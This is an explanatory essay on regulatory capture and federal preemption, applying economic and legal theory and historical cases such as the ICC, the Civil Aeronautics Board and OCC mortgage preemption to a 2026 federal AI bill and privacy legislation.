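# Regulatory Capture in the Technology Industry and Its Effect on Federal AI Preemption and Privacy Bills

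## What regulatory capture and federal preemption are

Regulatory capture occurs when industry influence on policymakers leads to policy that is against the public interest. Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Both are at issue when Congress considers a bill that would set national rules for an industry and cancel existing state rules. Supporters tend to describe such a bill as relief from dozens of conflicting state laws, while opponents tend to describe it as a favour to the companies that asked for it. Bills on artificial intelligence (AI) and personal data have been described in both ways.

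Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026. One clause would preempt any state or local law that specifically targets the development of AI models, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The clause has a three-year sunset, meaning it would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed it. The draft would also make developers report a critical safety incident to a federal centre within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in immediate danger of death or serious injury. New York's law on the most capable models and a bill that the Illinois legislature passed both set a deadline of 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*,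 which compares the draft with state laws.

The draft would benefit AI companies, but that does not settle whether the public would lose. A company would face one deadline for reporting incidents instead of several, and for most incidents it would have twelve more days than New York allows. New York's officials would learn of those incidents later. California would see little change, because its deadline already matches the draft's. Residents of states with no such law would gain outside audits of the largest developers and incident reports that their attorney general could opt to receive.

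### Stigler and the demand for regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He was attacking the belief that governments regulate industries mainly to protect the public. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", but scholars have identified the article with the idea ever since.

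Stigler started from the fact that the state can coerce people, which companies cannot do. An industry can use that power to collect subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitutes for its product or fix prices. He used the oil import quotas of his day to explain why industries often prefer other benefits to cash. The quotas cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. The industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash equally attractive, but existing refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer. Stigler hypothesized that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry.

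Stigler's evidence was weaker than his claim. He first studied state weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks had begun to take freight from the railways. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where rail hauls were long (so that trucks threatened the railways less) and where the roads were good. Together these factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The limits therefore matched private interests, but Stigler had no direct evidence of the lobbying that may have produced them, and the condition of the roads is as much a public concern as a private one. His second test used the dates when states began to license eleven occupations. He conceded that the results were "not robust", and more than half of his coefficients were statistically insignificant.

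### Why small groups out-organise large ones

A majority of voters would presumably reject oil quotas in a direct vote, so Stigler also had to explain why elected politicians supply such policies. An article in ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, traces part of his answer to the economist Mancur Olson. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Olson argued that a small group with much at stake per member will organise more easily than a large group whose members each have little at stake.

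Suppose, as an invented example, that a clause in a federal bill would bring five companies $20 million each and cost 50 million households $3 each. The companies would gain $100 million and the households would lose $150 million, so the country as a whole would lose $50 million. Suppose also that a serious lobbying campaign, on either side, costs $5 million. Any one of the companies could fund a successful campaign alone and still gain $15 million, so the campaign is likely to happen even if the other four pay nothing. The households could match it with ten cents each, but a household that pays nothing still benefits if enough others pay, which economists call free riding. An hour spent reading the bill is also worth more to most people than the $3, so few of them will ever hear of the clause.

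The same arithmetic would help five companies with a good cause, so their success would not prove capture. It also predicts that an industry should struggle when the losers are a small group too. Stigler found a hint of this among veterinarians, whose customers were mostly livestock farmers. States with a lot of livestock relative to their rural population licensed veterinarians later.

Later writers have criticized the theory as overstated. A retrospective essay in ProMarket says that Stigler "overclaims" and gives his most famous sentence as the main example. In *Corralling Capture*, the legal scholar David Freeman Engstrom goes further, finding little solid empirical evidence for the classic account. He notes that diffuse interests often do well, for example in environmental and consumer protection, while concentrated ones sometimes lose badly. Olson's logic therefore gives a reason to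 look for capture in a bill, but it does not show that capture occurred.

### Capture as a matter of degree

The economists Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman gave the idea a more flexible form in a 1994 article on trade policy, "Protection for Sale". In their model a government cares about two things, the contributions it receives from organised groups and the welfare of the public, and it chooses the policy that makes the following sum as large as possible:

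*G = C + aW*

Here *C* is contributions, *W* is the welfare of everyone in the country, including the companies' owners, and *a* is the weight the government puts on a dollar of public welfare relative to a dollar of contributions. If *a* were zero, the government would sell policy to the highest bidder. As *a* rises, buying a harmful policy requires larger contributions.

The five companies' clause would lower total welfare by $50 million. If *a* is 1, the government would accept it for any contribution above $50 million, which the companies could afford because they stand to gain $100 million. If *a* is 3, they would have to contribute more than $150 million, which exceeds their gain, so they would give up. They might still get a milder clause, though. One that brought them the same $100 million but cost households only $120 million would lower welfare by $20 million, so a government with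 an *a* of 3 would accept it for just over $60 million.

The model helps us think about capture but can't measure it, because nobody can observe *a* directly and real influence includes jobs, expertise and friendship as well as money. It does show why "captured or not captured" is too coarse. Engstrom similarly distinguishes between strong and weak capture. Under strong capture, special interests do so much harm that the public might be better off with no regulation. Under weak capture, regulation serves the public less well than it should but still does more good than harm. An AI bill with real safety duties and an overly generous exemption could be an instance of weak capture, in which case repealing the whole law would be a poor remedy.

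### Too much regulation, and too little

Stigler's examples mostly concern rules that are too strict, or strict in the wrong place. A costly licence protects the companies that already hold one. This can happen without anyone intending it. In Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman observes that large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a new medicine safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can. He says much the same of the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms, whose costs led many smaller banks to exit. Such rules can reduce competition and still be worth having on balance. Dickinson (2026) applies this concern to AI in *Law Proofing the Future*. He argues that laws written for one technology tend to entrench incumbents because the largest companies help shape them, and he would rather rely on general rules against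 fraud and injury.

An industry can also gain from rules that are too weak, or from having none. It may seek an exemption, a loose definition, a small enforcement budget or a moratorium, which is a ban on making or enforcing state laws for a set period. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews in early 2024 with AI policy experts, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most worried more about weak or absent regulation than about excessive regulation. Their examples included exemptions for particular companies, and duties that fall on the businesses using a model instead of on its maker. Most also thought that capture had not yet happened in US AI policy. The sample is small and the interviews predate the main federal bills, but they explain why both sides of the argument now use the word “capture”. One critic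 may call a bill captured because it burdens start-ups, another because it cancels a stricter state law, and a single bill could do both.

Legislatures can be captured as well as agencies, though people often picture an agency that has grown too close to the companies it supervises. Engstrom thinks agencies are most at risk in small decisions that few outsiders see, such as choosing not to bring an enforcement case, because formal rulemaking at least gives opponents notice and a chance to object. But he doubts that legislatures are safer. In 2012 both of Iowa's senators and two of its five representatives sat on agriculture committees, although political scientists dispute how far committee members generally differ from their colleagues. Stigler's account was about elected politicians from the start. He argued that an industry that wants a law must offer a party votes and resources.

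Industry may influence Congress while it writes a preemption statute, and may later influence the agency that enforces it. If the statute has removed the state laws and the federal agency does little to enforce the statute, states cannot fill the gap.

### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and requires state judges to follow it. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a legal primer for members of Congress, explains how courts apply the clause.

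Express preemption occurs when a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law. The federal pesticide statute, for instance, forbids states to impose labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones, but lets them regulate the sale and use of pesticides. How much state law is displaced therefore depends largely on the exact wording and on any savings clause, the part of a preemption provision that lists the state laws it leaves in place.

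Courts can also find preemption that Congress never spelled out. Field preemption applies when federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that no room remains for state law. In 1941 the Supreme Court struck down a Pennsylvania law that made foreigners register with the state, because Congress already had a complete scheme for registering them, even though the state law had much the same aim. Conflict preemption applies when a state law clashes with a federal one. Sometimes it is impossible to obey both. If a federal law banned avocados with more than 7% oil and a state law banned those with less than 8%, no grower could sell an avocado legally. In other cases, the state law is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve, which is a test that leaves judges much more room to disagree.

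The distinction between floors and ceilings is separate from these categories, and it often matters most to the politics of a bill. A floor is a federal minimum standard that leaves states free to be stricter. The federal hazardous waste statute sets a floor by protecting more stringent state requirements. A ceiling forbids states to be stricter, as the federal pesticide statute does for labels. Industries that sell nationwide have reason to prefer a ceiling, because under a floor each of the fifty states can still add its own requirements.

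A federal statute can set a ceiling without saying so in its text. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), an injured driver argued that Honda had been negligent under state law in selling a car with no driver's airbag. The federal safety statute had a savings clause that preserved common-law claims, the kind that judges develop through lawsuits, but the Supreme Court still ruled for Honda. Federal regulators had wanted carmakers to choose among several restraint systems while airbags came in gradually, and a state duty to fit airbags would have defeated that plan. In a later case about rear seatbelts, the Court let a similar claim proceed because giving carmakers a choice was not a significant federal objective there. The Court has sometimes presumed that Congress does not mean to displace the states' traditional powers, but it has applied that presumption too unevenly for a reader of a bill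 to rely on it.

An executive order cannot by itself void a state law. It is an instruction from the president to the executive branch, and the Supremacy Clause makes the Constitution, federal laws and treaties supreme over state law. A president can tell the Justice Department to sue a state, or tell an agency to write a regulation under powers Congress has already granted, and a court may then hold the state law preempted. In some fields an order has the force of law, but only because a statute or the Constitution gives the president that power. A president who wants to preempt state AI laws broadly therefore needs Congress to act.

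### Why the states legislated first

States have a general power to protect the health, safety and welfare of their residents, so they can regulate a new technology without federal permission. Congress can also regulate it under its power over interstate commerce, but a contested bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, a majority in the House and the president's signature. On privacy, Congress passed separate laws for particular kinds of data, including medical records, financial records and information about children online, but no general statute covering most other commercial uses of personal data. California passed a general privacy law for its residents in 2018, and other states followed. Federal privacy bills then stalled repeatedly, largely over whether to override those state laws and whether to let injured people sue.

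AI legislation has followed a similar course. Dickinson cites a count of more than 150 AI bills in the 2023–2024 Congress, and the Future of Privacy Forum describes limited movement towards enacting any of them. Meanwhile, state legislatures wrote rules on chatbots, automated decisions about jobs and the most capable models. The June 2026 draft borrows heavily from the state laws that its preemption clause would displace, with closely matching duties to publish safety plans, report incidents and protect whistleblowers.

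## What must be shown before a law counts as captured

AI companies may have asked the sponsors of the June 2026 draft to copy state AI laws so that no state could later go further, or the sponsors may have chosen rules they thought worked. The text fits both explanations, so a claim of capture would need evidence beyond the text.

In *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014), the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls the evidentiary standards of research on capture "rather low". Several generations of scholars have found that laws and agency decisions partly match what the regulated industry wanted, but few have shown that capture explains the match. Legislators may instead have been representing an industry that matters to their voters, or the industry and the public may have wanted the same thing.

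*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) gives several examples of capture being inferred from weak evidence. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, predicting that the commission would come to share the railroads' views. Scholars have often quoted his letter as evidence of capture, though it shows only what one interested observer expected. A century later the economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms had stopped asking for changes to a federal cotton-dust standard once they complied with it, and he presumed that they valued it as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, public support or the difficulty of changing American law could also have kept the standard in place.

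Stigler thought researchers should deduce the purpose of a law from its actual effects. The economist Roger Noll warned that every regulation moves income from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners is almost certain to find them.

### Carpenter and Moss's three requirements

Carpenter and Moss argue that anyone who claims capture must explain what the public interest is, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interests, and show that the industry deliberately sought this shift. The industry's efforts must plausibly have caused an appreciable part of the shift, though they need not be the only cause.

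The account of the public interest has to be "defeasible", meaning that evidence or argument could defeat it. For example, a critic could challenge the claim that officials need to hear of a dangerous AI failure within three days to limit the harm, by producing evidence that reports written that quickly are too poor to help anyone. The claim that a bill "is bad for ordinary people" is too vague to qualify.

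The ideal starting point for measuring a shift in a bill is the text Congress would have written without the industry's efforts. Nobody can observe that text, but an earlier draft or a rival bill may come close. If a committee's first draft gave companies three days to report an incident and its second gave them fifteen, the change is easy to see, and the dates of meetings and letters may help explain it.

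Action and intent are the hardest to prove. Carpenter and Moss want evidence that at least part of the industry "actively and knowingly" pushed policy away from the public interest. If that standard were applied literally, almost no law would count as captured, because lobbyists seldom write down that a clause will hurt the public and may sincerely believe it won't. A more practical test would require proof that companies deliberately sought the particular clause, and treat proof that they knew of the harm as an aggravating factor.

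Carpenter and Moss admit that such a high standard may lead them to miss real cases, but they think false diagnoses are currently far more common. They think even their best American example, the board that once controlled entry to the airline industry, does not meet the standard, because the industry's part in the policy is still hard to prove.

### Harm and influence as separate questions

Carpenter and Moss define capture as something that happens "consistently or repeatedly", a definition that suits an agency making hundreds of decisions better than a single statute. In *Regulatory Capture Recaptured*, a review of their book, Lodge (2014) writes that Carpenter uses different indicators for the capture of a statute and of the agency that applies it.

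Wei and colleagues' definition is easier to apply to a single bill. It requires both a harmful outcome and industry influence that caused that outcome through specific mechanisms, such as lobbying or donations.

A law counts as captured only if it harms the public and industry influence caused that harm. Suppose AI companies lobby for a single national form for reporting incidents, Congress adopts it, and officials receive better reports at lower cost. The companies influenced the law, but the public gained, so the law is not captured. Now suppose a committee aide accidentally leaves a word out of a definition and exempts half the industry. The public loses and the companies benefit, but they did nothing to cause it, so this is a policy failure without capture. Restrictions on lobbying would not have prevented it.

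The two definitions differ most over cultural capture, Wei and colleagues' term for officials absorbing an industry's assumptions through shared backgrounds, friendships or respect for its leaders. Wei and colleagues count this as a mechanism of influence but acknowledge that it is less clear-cut than the others. Carpenter and Moss would count it only if companies had set out to shape opinion for their own benefit and the public had suffered. A senator who admires technology founders and votes as they would like is therefore not necessarily captured under either definition, because the vote might be right.

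### Strong and weak capture

Engstrom's distinction between strong and weak capture, which turns on whether a law still does more good than harm, comes from Carpenter and Moss. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, put it in a simple formula. Let *B* be the benefits of a regulation, *K* its ordinary costs and *C* the damage that capture does to it. The value that remains is:

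*B − K − C*

Moss and Carpenter compare a policy's net benefit after capture with the minimum that would make the policy worth having. If that minimum is zero, capture is weak when the net benefit is positive and strong when it is negative. For example, a hypothetical law has benefits of $100 million a year and costs of $60 million. If companies win an exemption that destroys $25 million of the benefits, the law is still worth $15 million a year, so the capture is weak. If the exemption destroys $50 million, the capture is strong because the public would be $10 million a year better off without the law.

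A large *C* does not always mean strong capture. A law worth $1 billion could lose $300 million to industry influence and still be well worth keeping, while a law worth $5 million that lost $10 million would be worse than no law. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare. They also think most regulation suffers from some undue influence, so a finding of weak capture is less damning than it may sound.

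Carpenter and Moss judge a captured law against a world without that law. For a preemption bill, that world still includes the state laws the bill would cancel. A federal AI law might be worth $15 million in a country with no other AI rules, but if it cancelled state laws worth $30 million, the country would lose $15 million by passing it. A critic who looked only at the federal duties would call this weak capture, or none, even though it could be strong capture.

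Carpenter and Moss define "corrosive capture" as industry influence that makes regulation weaker than the public interest requires, and they give federal preemption of state rules as one way to achieve it. Repeal may be the wrong answer to strong capture of this kind, because the public's complaint is that the rules do too little, and Carpenter and Moss suggest replacing the rules instead. They also think deregulation by elected legislators is less likely to meet their definition than deregulation by an agency, because voters can punish legislators for it. This gives Congress some benefit of the doubt, though less when a preemption clause is obscure.

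### Where accusations go wrong

The most common mistake is to infer capture just because a company likes a law. A law may benefit a company by coincidence, through a legislator's mistake, or as a by-product of serving the public. The company's influence may even improve the law. *Regulatory capture and quality* (Tai, 2016) models an industry that can win over an official partly by producing useful information. If nobody could sway the official, the industry would have less reason to produce that information, so complete immunity to influence is not generally best for the public. In the model, the ideal official starts out more hostile to the industry than the public's representatives are, but can be persuaded by useful information.

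Proof of misconduct doesn't prove capture either. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, many people said that the Minerals Management Service, the federal agency that oversaw offshore drilling, had been captured. Some of its officials had taken bribes and lavish gifts from oil companies. But according to Wallach's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, the political scientist Christopher Carrigan found broad public support for the agency's priority of producing more energy. The bribes deserved punishment, but the agency might have opened the same waters to drilling without them.

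Another mistake is to treat an accusation of capture as evidence of it. Reiss (2012) calls capture the "boo-word" of the administrative state and a "discussion ender". She prefers the empirical question of when close ties between regulators and industry serve the public. Companies also make the accusation, and Wei and colleagues doubt that some of them are sincere, citing apparently self-serving statements by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, among others. A firm that invests in start-ups has an interest in describing safety rules as a plot by larger companies. Such a firm could still be right, but its accusation adds little to whatever evidence it offers.

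People who allege capture also tend to overlook the companies that lost. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission declined to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting. David Moss and Jonathan Decker went back to the records and found that broadcasters had been split, with some of them giving expansion its strongest support. Engineers feared interference, manufacturers feared that existing radios would become obsolete, and amateurs did not want to give up their frequencies. Later writers who said that established broadcasters had shut out rivals relied heavily on one magazine of the period. Moss and Carpenter put the evidence for capture in this case at "essentially zero". AI companies are divided too. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described companies that want different and sometimes opposite policies, so an apparent victory for the industry may be a victory for one part of it over another.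 A clause that benefits one group of companies could still be captured, but anyone making that claim would have to say which group and show how it won.

Finally, critics often call a policy captured while legislators are still debating it. Wei and colleagues warn that this can be premature and counterproductive. A bill's text can change in committee, on the floor or in negotiations between the two chambers, and most bills never become law. Opponents still have good reason to point out, before the vote, who asked for a clause and what harm it would do. But if Congress removes the clause, that is evidence that the industry's influence had limits.

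### Baptists and bootleggers

Some bills attract both sincere and self-interested supporters. In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle joined a White House council that reviewed proposed regulations. He was surprised that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules and occasionally feared he would get rid of them. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this with the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to close for the day.

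Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), added that bootleggers care about the details of a law that Baptists support on principle. A ban on drinking on Sundays would suit the Baptists but ruin the bootleggers' sales on their best day. One of his examples is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required new coal-fired power plants to install expensive scrubbers even if they burned clean coal. Most environmental groups welcomed the requirement, and so did producers of dirty eastern coal, because plants could no longer avoid the cost of scrubbers by buying cleaner western coal. A limit on emissions would have let each plant choose the cheaper method. Yandle treats such technology mandates, along with exemptions for existing plants, as clues that bootleggers influenced a law.

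They are only clues, and Yandle sometimes relies on them too heavily. He also counts the protection of the northern spotted owl as a success for bootleggers and Baptists. Limits on logging in federal forests pushed up timber prices, and Weyerhaeuser, a timber company with its own land, earned $86.6 million in one quarter, 81% more than a year earlier. But he gives no evidence that Weyerhaeuser campaigned for the limits, which followed court decisions and regulatory actions. Carpenter and Moss would want proof that the company helped bring about the limits as well as profiting from them.

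A similar alliance could form around an AI bill. People who fear dangerous AI and a large developer that expects to obtain a licence easily might both support licensing the most capable models. People who sincerely want one national rule might ally with companies that want a weak one. Neither group's support shows whether the bill is captured. Clauses that only the companies need are more useful evidence. If a licence costs $10 million but a $10,000 fee would pay for the same safety checks, the extra charge does nothing for the safety advocates, but an established company may value it highly.

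### Disagreement over the public interest

Showing that a law is captured requires a rough idea of what the public interest is, and people disagree about that. When Wei and colleagues asked their interviewees what AI regulation should achieve, they heard 14 distinct goals, including transparency, innovation, privacy and community empowerment. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven.

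Wallach argues that people who call a policy the product of capture are passing off an accusation of bad faith as neutral science. They no longer have to explain why the policy is bad, and can dismiss anyone who defends it as a tool of special interests. He criticizes Susan Webb Yackee for inferring capture at the Department of Transportation, in one study, from an industry's heavy and consistent influence on the department's rules. He says that without an account of the public good, she could not tell whether companies had captured the department or won the argument on the merits. Wallach would prefer that politicians criticize policies on their merits, and he sympathizes with Judge Richard Posner's suggestion that scholars stop using the term.

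In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter proposes a more practical benchmark, which is to measure an agency's conduct against the intent of the statutes Congress has passed. This works reasonably well for judging an agency that fails to enforce an AI law. It doesn't work for judging the law itself, because if companies have captured the statute, its intent already reflects their influence.

The best reply to Wallach is that a claim of capture needs only a stated benchmark that others can attack, not a complete theory of the public interest. The claim becomes much more convincing if it holds under several benchmarks. Suppose a clause exempts one company from reporting incidents and saves it a trivial amount of money. People who care most about safety, fair competition or transparency will all object, so their disagreements hardly matter. A clause that delays safety tests to speed up medical research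 is different, because people who weigh those goals differently will reach opposite conclusions. It would be more honest to call that a dispute about values than to call the clause captured.

Critics who drop the word "capture" and judge a policy only on its merits still need some view of what is good for the public. They also lose the claim about how the policy came about. That claim is worth keeping where the evidence supports it, because a law that went wrong through lobbying calls for different safeguards from one that went wrong through ignorance. Wallach is right, though, that the argument about merits should come first, since a clause that does the public no harm is not a case of capture.

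### A checklist for judging a bill

1. Identify the exact clause and its status. Companies may have captured one clause and had no effect on the rest. Until Congress enacts the clause, evidence can support a finding of influence and a forecast of harm, but not a finding of capture.

2. State what the public interest requires and what evidence would prove that account wrong. Then try a second account that a reasonable opponent would accept. If the verdict depends on which one is used, report a disagreement about values.

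3. Compare the clause with the likeliest alternative, such as the wording of an earlier draft. Good evidence that the public would do no better under the alternative clears the clause, however hard companies lobbied for it.

4. List the companies that gain and the companies that lose, and find out what each of them asked for. If the companies that gain most opposed the clause, a claim that they captured it is in serious trouble.

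5. Look for proof that companies sought this clause before it appeared in the text. Proposed wording, letters and records of meetings count for more than general support for the bill or applause after the vote.

6. Test other explanations. Voters may have wanted the clause, independent experts may have recommended it first, or a sponsor may have traded it for votes that had nothing to do with the industry. Evidence that Congress would have adopted the clause anyway clears it of capture, even if it is a bad clause.

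7. If the evidence does support capture, judge its strength. Compare the whole law with the rules that would apply without it, including every state law that it would cancel.

8. Keep "unproven" apart from "cleared". Much lobbying happens in private, so a lack of records leaves the question open. To clear a bill, someone needs positive evidence that the public is no worse off or that the industry's efforts made no appreciable difference.

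## Earlier cases: railroads, airlines, mortgage lending and email

Critics have described federal control of railroads, trucks and airlines as regulatory capture, and some say the same of the federal rules that displaced state laws on mortgages and marketing email. People can study what happened after these policies took effect, which they can't yet do for a bill now before Congress. The cases differ greatly in how well they support the charge of capture when harm and industry influence must each be proved separately.

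### The Interstate Commerce Commission

Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act in 1887 after years of complaints from farmers and merchants. The Act required railroads to charge "reasonable and just" rates, banned secret rebates, and restricted charging more for a short trip than for a longer one on the same line. It also created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the first major federal regulatory agency.

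The Interstate Commerce Act banned pools, the agreements to share traffic or revenue that railroads had been using to try to end their price wars. The ban is evidence against the common account that the railroads wanted the regulation, because an industry writing its own law would be unlikely to outlaw its main tool for stabilizing rates. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023) gives a version of that account by the economist Randy Holcombe, who writes that several railroads failed in a recession in 1884, that the industry wanted stable rates, and that the ICC in effect turned it into a cartel.

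*Regulation and the theory of legislative choice* rejects both the pure cartel and the pure public-interest explanations of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887. Different interests were strong in different committees and chambers, and a bill had to pass both the House and the Senate. The House backed a bill from John Reagan of Texas that banned pools and left enforcement to the courts, while the Senate preferred a commission. The final Act included both the ban and the commission.

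In 1892 Richard Olney wrote to a railroad president advising against repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. The president was still considering repeal five years after the Act passed, so the railroads probably had not got the law they wanted. Olney thought the commission's supervision was almost entirely nominal, but he was describing the commission "as its functions have now been limited by the courts". Carpenter and Moss include that condition in their longer extract, but shorter quotations often omit it.

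Congress later removed that condition by letting the ICC set maximum rates in 1906 and suspend proposed increases in 1910. That year the eastern railroads asked for a 10% rise in freight rates, according to Wilson Quarterly's *Killing the Railroads*, which summarizes an article by Phillip Longman. The ICC refused in 1911. Longman criticizes the agency for mismanaging the railroads, not for coming to share their views as Olney had predicted.

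The historian William Novak makes a broader objection to the usual story in *A Revisionist History of Regulatory Capture* (2014). He traces the capture thesis to the years after the Second World War and sees it as an early part of a general attack on the American regulatory state. Earlier reformers also worried about private influence, but they saw it in legislatures and created commissions partly to escape it. If Novak is right, people who cite the ICC as the original captured agency are interpreting its founding through a later theory.

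By the 1930s trucks were taking freight from the railroads, and the Motor Carrier Act of 1935 put interstate trucking under the ICC. Trucking companies already operating on 1 June 1935 could keep their routes by right. A newcomer that wanted to carry goods for the general public had to prove that "public convenience and necessity" required its service, and existing carriers could argue before the ICC that it did not. Truckers also had to publish their rates in advance, and the ICC could forbid rates that were too low.

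The railroads, the ICC and many state regulators campaigned for this law. The larger trucking companies resisted it at first but later supported it. Farmers opposed it and won an exemption for trucks carrying unprocessed farm goods, which later allowed a rough test of what the law cost. In the 1950s the courts decided that the exemption covered dressed and frozen poultry, and Department of Agriculture surveys found that trucking rates for poultry then fell by about a third. Carriers also bought and sold ICC certificates for large sums, which they would not have done if the ICC had given certificates to any competent applicant.

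Supporters of the 1935 law had serious reasons for it. Thousands of drivers with a single truck and no savings were cutting their rates in the Depression, and supporters feared that these drivers were neglecting their brakes and driving without enough sleep. Shippers wanted to know that a carrier would still exist next month. Joseph Eastman, who did most to shape the law, was a protégé of the reformer Louis Brandeis and was not regarded as a railroad man. But rules on brakes and driving hours deal with unsafe trucks directly, while limits on the number of trucking companies and a ban on low rates mainly help existing trucking companies and railroads.

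The case for capture is therefore weak for 1887 and fairly strong for the entry and rate clauses of 1935. The 1935 case is still incomplete, because Eastman and the ICC might have persuaded Congress without the railroads' help. When Congress opened trucking to more competition in 1980, the truckers' main trade association and the Teamsters union, which represented many drivers, both fought to keep the old system.

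### The Civil Aeronautics Board

The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 gave a federal agency, soon reorganized as the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), control over which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. Existing airlines received certificates by right. The Board later licensed some small carriers to serve minor towns, but it kept new companies out of the main business of the large "trunk" airlines. A Senate subcommittee chaired by Edward Kennedy counted 79 applications to enter the scheduled domestic industry between 1950 and 1974, and the Board had granted none of them.

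A closed industry is not necessarily an expensive one. To show harm, someone had to find out what fares would have been without the Board, and the limits of federal power happened to provide an answer. An airline that never left its home state did not need the Board's permission. Pacific Southwest Airlines had flown inside California since 1949, and Southwest Airlines began flying inside Texas in 1971. Kennedy's subcommittee set their fares beside the Board's fares on routes of similar length in the mid-1970s:

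| Route | Miles | Fare | Under the CAB? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles–San Francisco | 338 | $18.75 | No |
| Chicago–Minneapolis | 339 | $38.89 | Yes |
| Dallas–Houston | 239 | $23.15 (nights and weekends $13.89) | No |
| Las Vegas–Los Angeles | 236 | $28.70 | Yes |

The California fare was 52% below the fare from Chicago to Minneapolis. The airlines replied that California had good weather and that Los Angeles to San Francisco was one of the busiest routes in the world, so planes there were easy to fill. They added that profits on busy routes paid for flights to small towns. They were partly right, since the cost of a flight depends on more than distance. But Texas has plenty of bad weather, and the low-fare airlines saved much of their money by fitting more seats into each plane and selling more of them. United and Western, two airlines the Board regulated, also cut their California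 fares to match Pacific Southwest. They charged far less per mile where they faced a rival, which is hard to attribute to weather.

California also regulated its airlines. The state's utilities commission oversaw fares and, from 1965, controlled entry. The comparison was therefore between two kinds of regulation, and California's had let a low-fare competitor in before the state began controlling entry. If a single national regulator had controlled every flight, there would have been no airline outside its authority to use as a comparison.

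Some of the evidence of influence is good. The airlines' trade association lobbied for the 1938 Act, and most of the large airlines (though not United) opposed deregulation forty years later. When Southwest tried to start service, three established airlines kept it in court for more than three years. These companies valued closed markets and worked to keep them. Carpenter and Moss still doubt that the case meets their standard. They quote Donald Baker of the Justice Department, who told senators in 1975 that regulatory agencies had generally used their discretion in favour of the companies they regulated. But Baker was an antitrust official arguing for a change in the law, and his opinion does not establish why the Board rejected any particular applicant.

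Congress had its own reasons to regulate airlines in 1938. Airlines were bidding next to nothing for government mail contracts to secure routes, and legislators feared bankruptcies and crashes in an industry that taxpayers were subsidizing. Those fears were much less convincing by 1970. The Board did not make the airlines very rich either, because companies that could not compete on price competed by running frequent, half-empty flights. The economists Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston later estimated that deregulation benefited travellers by about $6 billion a year in 1977 dollars, and that airlines gained too.

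The airline case is the strongest of the four. The harm is about as well established as any in regulatory history, and the industry clearly sought the law and defended it, although the Board's individual decisions are harder to explain. The remedy was also a form of preemption. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 phased out the Board's control of fares and routes and barred states from regulating airline "rates, routes, or services", so that they could not reimpose the controls Congress was removing.

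### The Comptroller and predatory lending

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, supervises national banks, which have federal charters. From 1999, states passed laws against predatory lending, which covers mortgages with abusive fees, penalties for early repayment, or terms the borrower had little chance of meeting. In August 2003 the OCC ruled, at the request of National City Bank, that Georgia's law did not apply to the bank or its subsidiaries, which included First Franklin, a subprime lender (one that lends to people with weak credit).

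In January 2004 the OCC did the same for all national banks. Its rule displaced state laws that "obstruct, impair, or condition" the powers a bank holds under federal law, including laws on loan terms, disclosure and licensing. A companion rule barred state officials from suing national banks to enforce even the state laws that still applied. Members of both houses introduced resolutions to overturn the rules, but Congress did not act on them in time, according to an article published by the Federalist Society.

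The Comptroller, John Hawke (2004), defended the rules before the Senate Banking Committee. He argued that banks operating nationwide needed predictable standards, while states, counties and even cities were writing their own. The rules also prohibited loans that relied mainly on the value of the borrower's home instead of the borrower's ability to repay. This ban applied in every state, including the majority that had no predatory-lending law. Hawke also pointed out that 46 state attorneys general had said abuses were largely confined to lenders other than banks. Whalen (2004), in an OCC paper titled *The Wealth Effects of OCC Preemption Announcements*, added that state laws seemed to burden smaller multistate banks most, which is some evidence that large banks were not the only ones that stood to gain.

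Arthur Wilmarth (2004), a law professor who had advised state bank regulators for more than twenty years, told the same committee that the OCC had a conflict of interest. Fees from national banks paid for nearly all of its budget, and the largest banks paid the most. A bank can change its charter, so an agency that offers freedom from state law may attract more banks and more fees. Wilmarth added that in the previous decade the OCC had issued no public orders against any of the nine largest national banks for breaking a consumer protection law.

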